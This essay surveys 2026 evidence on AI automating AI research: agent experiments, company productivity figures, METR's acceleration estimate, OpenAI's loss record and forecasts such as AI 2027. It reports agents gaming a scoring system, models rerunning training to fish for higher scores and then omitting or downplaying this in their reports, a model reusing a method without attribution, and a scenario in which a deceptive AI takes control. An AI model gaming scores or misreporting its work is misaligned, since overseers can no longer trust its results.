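In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents carried out an entire project on an open problem in AI safety. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label its examples. This stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. Each method was scored by the share it recovered of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

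Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They proposed and tested their own ideas and shared their findings in an online forum.

The contest was uneven, because the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents could devise new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked. Some abused this by changing one answer at a time and using the change in score to work out which label was correct. They also retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and new ones appeared after the researchers patched the system.

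To check whether the agents' discoveries were real, Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming problems, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, since they tried only a simple way of getting judgements from the model.

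It is still unknown whether the agents' best method would work on a commercial model, because the production test used a different method. The original experiments used models with only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and small experiments may reveal little about large models, a problem that also complicates the economic estimates.

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general ability. Transfer was more successful than in the earlier experiment, and the best method for deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents again had a score to improve, this time from existing benchmarks.

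AI agents failed in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, even though they had a clear score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), teaches a model using its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

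Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. Owen and Bye had to check every result, which reduces the value of handing research to AI.

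The experiment had no human control group. Owen and Bye chose SDPO because it had worked, and most researchers who try to invent a training method presumably produce nothing as good. An AI could therefore fail to match SDPO and still be as good as an ordinary researcher. But whether AI accelerates research depends on whether it can find the successes, even if most of its attempts fail.

### Open questions without a score

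Much research has no score to optimise, so someone has to judge the result. One approach is to submit AI-written papers for peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes them up. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and one passed the first round of review. That success rate was below average for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions.

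Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) think peer review is too erratic to establish whether AI agents can do such research. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only those accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle them reliably. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, giving one a 2 and the other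 a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

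When those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and fell back on less ambitious claims. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after 5. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and never started again with a new approach, even though they had more than half of their model budget left at the end. The AI reviewers might one day provide a training signal for better research. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality.

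To check whether the software around the model had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. The model failed in much the same way, though it used up its budget in just over two days. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have reduced its performance in Epoch AI's test.

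Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. Anthropic has a stake in the opposite conclusion, since it sells the models it tests. The grades were so low that bias probably did not change the verdict on the two papers, but it could have affected which questions the team chose and how it explained the failures.

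### Why the results diverge

The human standard changes from one experiment to the next along with the task.

| Test | Human work behind the comparison | What guided the AI | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code (Anthropic) | Four to eight hours | Running time | About 52 times as fast, against 4 |
| Choosing experiments (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Up to 120 hours, plus reading | A score after each experiment | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
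| Weak model training a strong one (Wen and colleagues) | Two people for seven days | A score after each submission | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | A successful published project | Performance against a strong method | 15% of the human gain |
| Unpublished research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Months of work | Reviews by AI systems | Both papers rejected |

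AI did better than people who had worked for hours or days, but worse than people who had worked for months or whose project was a known success. Its apparent weakness on open-ended research may therefore come partly from the tougher comparison, and no experiment has yet checked this by giving people and AI the same open question and six days to work on it.

Some studies varied one condition at a time, which gives better evidence about causes than comparing one study with another. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their tasks and gave the models only a general description of the goal. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. A clear score helps, perhaps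 by a factor of two on tasks like these, but that is too little to explain the difference between a 97% success and two rejections.

An agent can use a score to reject bad ideas, but it still has to come up with good ones. Wen and colleagues gave each of their nine agents a different broad direction to explore. When they let a second team choose its own directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. People therefore contributed to the better result by choosing the directions as well as the problem. The agents also had a lot of room to improve, because the methods that the two researchers tuned had left 77% of the gap, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to beat an already strong method.

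Prior exposure to the answer also helps, though less than one might expect. Epoch AI tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than any other model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. The models therefore struggled to make a known method work, as well as to invent one.

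How much these failures matter for the forecast depends on what kind of research AI companies mostly do. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that companies might automate AI research without solving open-ended questions like the two in the study. If most research is of the kind Anthropic describes, the experiments give much stronger support to the first premise of the argument for racing, that AI will do most AI research by 2027 or 2028, than to full recursive self-improvement. But people would still do the rest of the research, which would limit the speed-up under Amdahl's law.

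### What a test of full recursive self-improvement would need

Such a test would have to cover far more of the job. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that go into AI research at a leading company, and each experiment so far covers only a few. A single task that AI can't do can hold up the rest. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that even those two models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work, though not all of those tasks were AI research.

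The AI would also have to choose its own problems and decide which results to trust. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. Removing people from the test would show whether misleading reports like those from Sol and Fable 5 misdirect the research when nobody checks them. The comparison with human researchers would need the same question and budget, and several attempts, so that one lucky success did not set the standard.

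Most importantly, the test would have to run for more than one generation. An AI system would build a successor, the successor would build the next model with the same number of chips, and researchers would check whether the gains grew or came faster. This would directly show the feedback that economists have had to infer from past data. Kirgis and colleagues list one partial precedent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code and the system keeps versions based on their benchmark scores. But some parts of its search process stay fixed, and rewriting an agent's code is a much smaller job than training a new model.

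A company could test the full cycle on small models, but the results might not hold for large ones. A successful test at full scale would itself be recursive self-improvement, so governments that want a warning beforehand will have to rely on partial tests and on companies' records of their own research.

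## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies use their newest models for their own research before selling them, so a feedback loop would appear in their internal records before outsiders could see it. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research unnoticed, because current reporting rules either do not properly cover internal use or do not specify what companies must report. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

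AI companies have reason to publish impressive figures, which promote their products to customers and investors. Anthropic, for example, has filed to sell shares to the public. Companies also have reason to withhold the details that would let others check those figures, because the details can help competitors.

Most of the published figures measure activity, such as how much code AI writes. A few measure how quickly the models improve, which is more direct evidence of whether progress is accelerating.

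### Code, output and autonomy

Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

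Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says that it does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no reason to pad their work. But some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it is very unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

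In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since, so the trial doesn't show how they affect programmers now, but it is still a reason to be cautious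 about self-reports. Self-reported speedups have kept rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the informal estimates of Anthropic's staff at about twelvefold by November.

According to Anthropic data that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This is the figure closest to the first premise of the argument for racing, that AI will do most AI research. It is lower than the share of code that AI writes, which is over 80%, because people still closely direct most of the work in which AI writes code. If the 26% took no staff time and AI gave no help with the rest, the same staff could do only about 1.35 times as much research. The speed of the rise is more striking than the level, but five months is a short record, and the result depends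 on where the company draws the line between high-level and closer supervision.

Some of these measures also rely on AI to grade AI's work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another instance of Claude graded the sessions.

OpenAI and Google describe a similar change but give fewer numbers. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though to varying degrees. These statements make it unlikely that Anthropic is an exception, but they do not show how much faster OpenAI or Google works.

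### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose an engineer used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 5 hours reviewing colleagues' code, and 15 hours deciding what to build and interpreting the results. If AI now does all the writing instantly, the same work takes 20 hours, and the engineer can do twice as much in a week. Producing eight times as much code would take 40 hours of review, leaving no time to decide what to build.

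The hours are invented, but any realistic split leads to the same problem. To get much beyond a doubling, the engineer has to review faster, review less carefully or hand the reviewing to AI as well. Anthropic has begun to hand reviewing to Claude, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. For the same reason, the test does not show how many of the bugs that engineers catch would get past Claude.

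Research also needs experiments, and faster engineers do not bring more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of people and AI. If labour rose eightfold and research compute stayed the same, software would improve 8^0.55, or about 3.1, times as fast. Models improve through both better software and larger training runs. If the two had contributed equally to past progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, models would improve (3.1 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.1, times as fast.

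So even an eightfold gain in research labour would only about double the pace of progress, and producing eight times as much code is a much smaller gain than that. The exponents behind this estimate are assumptions. The more a company could replace experiments with thought, the larger its speedup would be.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

With Anthropic's permission, a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's internal benchmark results, training compute and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that improvement on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before.

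Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR estimated the speedup using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

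The public models alone could be explained by one large jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a mixture also fits well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. There are too few models to distinguish reliably between 1.6 and 1.9, but either would be a substantial acceleration.

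METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is harder to assess because Anthropic removed the reasons from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers, which is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the central judgement.

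There are reasons to give METR's word some weight. METR used Anthropic's models for free but took no payment from the company, and it publicly criticised the redactions even though it could lose future access for doing so. The result also went against expectations. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

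Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80% share attributed to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half after allowing for this extra research compute. The calculation relies on Anthropic's incentives, without figures on what the company did. It also leaves open how to divide the credit between AI and compute, because by Tadepalli's own account Anthropic would have bought the extra chips in response to what AI could do. The dispute matters for export controls because a chip shortage could slow an acceleration that needs a growing supply of chips.

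Changes in training methods can also make benchmark scores rise faster. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, along with more reinforcement learning and more compute for running each model. One measure showed no acceleration. It used programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably influenced Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and expects AI's contribution to have grown since.

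Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, worked backwards from its result to estimate how much AI must be multiplying researchers' labour. Doubling the overall pace of progress through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra settled on a gain of about tenfold and noted that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

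The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra considers substantially more or less than tenfold plausible, and staff estimates of this kind tend to run high. If experiments matter more than labour, researchers would need an even larger gain to produce the same result. In that case, something besides AI probably contributed.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its share filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR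 agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks stop being useful when models approach full marks, as METR found with some of Anthropic's. Pretraining loss does not have this problem. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The model gives every possible next piece a probability, and the loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter, its loss would be log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. Perplexity converts the loss into the equivalent number of equally likely choices, which for this model is 4.

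*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, discloses the prediction loss of OpenAI's models, although the figures give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. The figures go back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested the models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that the other methods used to build AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

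In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February (about 0.12) than in the four years before (about 0.09). Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown, because each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

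The sevenfold increase is less dramatic than it sounds because the starting rate was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mostly through training after pretraining. Early progress may also look slower than it was, partly because of a change in measurement. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the way it divides text into pieces, and longer pieces are harder to predict. If the company did not correct for this, its later models look worse than they were. Ord worries that the measurement produced the overall shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

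### How much of the fall AI explains

The timing of the change suggests that AI assistance did not start it. By outside estimates, OpenAI's largest training runs last three to four months, so a model that appeared in early 2026 had to begin training in 2025, after researchers had worked out how to train it. At that time, AI was only beginning to take over programming at Anthropic.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, proposes a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a base model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but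 thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

A backlog could account for much of the apparent sevenfold acceleration. Loss fell by about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026. Spread over that period, when people did the work, the fall is 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the old rate. A backlog explains the continuing fall less well with each new model, because OpenAI can use it up only once.

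Better training data is another possible explanation. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The study covers only small models and ends before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but it shows that choosing text well can produce large gains. OpenAI also tests its models on code, so a larger share of code in the training data would lower the loss more than it improved the models at other things.

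These explanations overlap with AI assistance. An agent might choose the training data or repair a failing run, and its work would appear in the record as better data or better use of compute. Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki sees a possible burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The published figures are good evidence that OpenAI's base models have recently improved quickly, but they give little support to the claim that AI caused the improvement.

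### What loss leaves out

Pachocki would like companies to base shared safety limits on perplexity. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, also falling over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time in between to find better ways to train models.

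The first objection is well supported. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, but both findings suggest that a company could accelerate through reinforcement learning while its loss hardly moved.

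Companies might also game a limit on loss. In a deliberately silly example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a company trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, which makes its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick. Gaming is a serious problem for a limit but less of one for a historical record, because OpenAI had no limit to evade when it trained these models.

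According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledges several drawbacks of using loss to measure progress. Companies cannot easily compare their figures, nobody knows how low loss can go, and a given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability. A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore cannot be converted into a figure for how much faster progress is.

### Data that would settle the matter

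The companies already hold much of what outsiders would need to tell whether AI is driving the acceleration.

- **How research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI.** Cunningham and colleagues list this among the biggest unknowns. Yearly figures would show whether research compute grew as Tadepalli supposes, and help to establish whether extra labour can replace experiments.
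- **How fast software efficiency grows, and at what scale the company measures it.** As Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the answer depends on how companies measure progress, because some methods help more in larger training runs.
- **What share of technical advances AI produced.** Cunningham and colleagues ask for this as a direct measure of how much models contribute. Code counts cannot replace it, because one good idea may take ten lines.
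- **Loss and capability scores for every large model, with its training dates and compute.** These would help to separate the effect of a larger model, or of a backlog like OpenAI's, from that of faster research.
- **How long people spend reviewing AI's work, and how often they find serious faults.** If review time per change falls while faults stay rare, the human bottleneck is easing. If faults rise, some of the apparent speed comes from skipping checks.

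METR saw some internal information at Anthropic, including estimates of software progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not publish it. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving its models and making them safe. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures, in a standard form, to officials and independent auditors. Competitors would not see the figures, and officials would not have to rely on what each company chose to reveal.

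## Forecasts and surveys that point to 2027 and 2028

Experiments and company records show how much AI research AI can do now. To estimate when AI will do most of this research, forecasters have to extend a trend or rely on judgement, and many arrive at 2027 or 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* helped to popularise the 2027 date. But forecasters who name the same year often mean different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses three milestones.

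- Automated coder: AI that programs so well that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Some people call this superintelligence.

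The first premise of the argument for racing is that AI will do most AI research. This requires AI with abilities somewhere between those of an automated coder and those of a superhuman AI researcher. Full recursive self-improvement requires roughly a superhuman AI researcher, because no people remain to do the parts that AI does badly.

### The time horizon

Many of the dates rest at least partly on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR first pays people to do a set of software tasks. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, they have up to eight hours and earn extra for speed or success, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a curve fitted to each model's results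 estimates how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025. By January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the first six years, but growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A later LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

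A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. To get from 12 hours to a month, the horizon has to double 3.8 times, and to get to a year it has to double 7.4 times. Counting from February 2026 gives these dates:

| Time per doubling | Tasks of a working month | Tasks of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
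| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

AI systems would therefore be able to complete month-long tasks in 2027 if progress follows the recent trend, and in 2028 if it follows the older, slower one. This is probably the simplest explanation of why those two years come up so often.

Chan and colleagues use the same measure for their tentative estimate that AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They put the recent doubling time at about three months. At that rate, AI could do a three-month project of 500 hours by mid-2027, a year before their date. Their estimate therefore allows for a slowdown, since doubling every five months would still be fast enough to reach that level by mid-2028.

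The starting point is much less certain than the table suggests. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". If the time horizon doubles every four months, this interval alone means models could reach month-long tasks at any time from July 2026 to October 2027.

The interval is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. When a model solves almost everything, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to half. Harder tasks are expensive to make because METR would have to pay people to spend weeks or months on each one. Poleg's *The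 Task Horizon* charts METR's results for 26 models, ending in April 2026. Forecasts of month-long tasks thus extend the trend well beyond the range METR can measure accurately.

Even an accurate time horizon would not be enough to predict when coding will be automated, because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Real jobs also involve vague goals, other people and earlier decisions, which are hard to include in a self-contained test. A model that fails half the time is also useful only if someone can identify its failures.

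The trend could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' compute. Companies could quickly multiply the compute they used for reinforcement learning while its share was small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. However, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee revisited forecasts for 2026 made on 14 January and found after only a few weeks that the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

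### AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. The forecast is a story with dates and numbers. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and experience at OpenAI.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. It has a superhuman coder by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by about September and superintelligence by the end of the year. In mid-2026 China's leaders decide they are falling behind, so they merge the work of the country's AI companies into one national project and gather its chips at a single site. China still has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its models are about six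 months behind OpenBrain's. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's best models, which keeps the contest close.

Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on because China is only months behind, and AI eventually takes control and wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a model that people can monitor more easily and still reaches superintelligence first, and the United States makes a deal with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer both endings as predictions and recommend neither. People on both sides of the debate about racing can cite the scenario, because close competition causes the catastrophe in one ending and an American lead allows time for caution in the other.

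One of the critics, FutureSearch (2025), is a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timeline forecast. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Six months after publication, it was still defending the longer estimate. It cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had said "Actually making it work" when asked what was holding back coding agents.

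The title was also misleading. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, but that their median dates, which they considered as likely to be too early as too late, had been somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, though the group's model gave December 2028. Lifland had chosen a later date to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

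The forecasts also depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, whether it started at one minute or one day. There is reason to expect some shortening, since a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. But a few years of noisy data aren't enough to determine how much, and the AI Futures Project concedes that disagreement on this point can produce very different dates.

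### How the authors' dates have moved

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. METR's revised task set had shown faster growth in time horizons, and new models had continued that trend. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, as he assumes, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

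The group then looked for evidence that depends less on such judgements. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

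The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study in early 2026 found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast date for the automated coder back by about a year.

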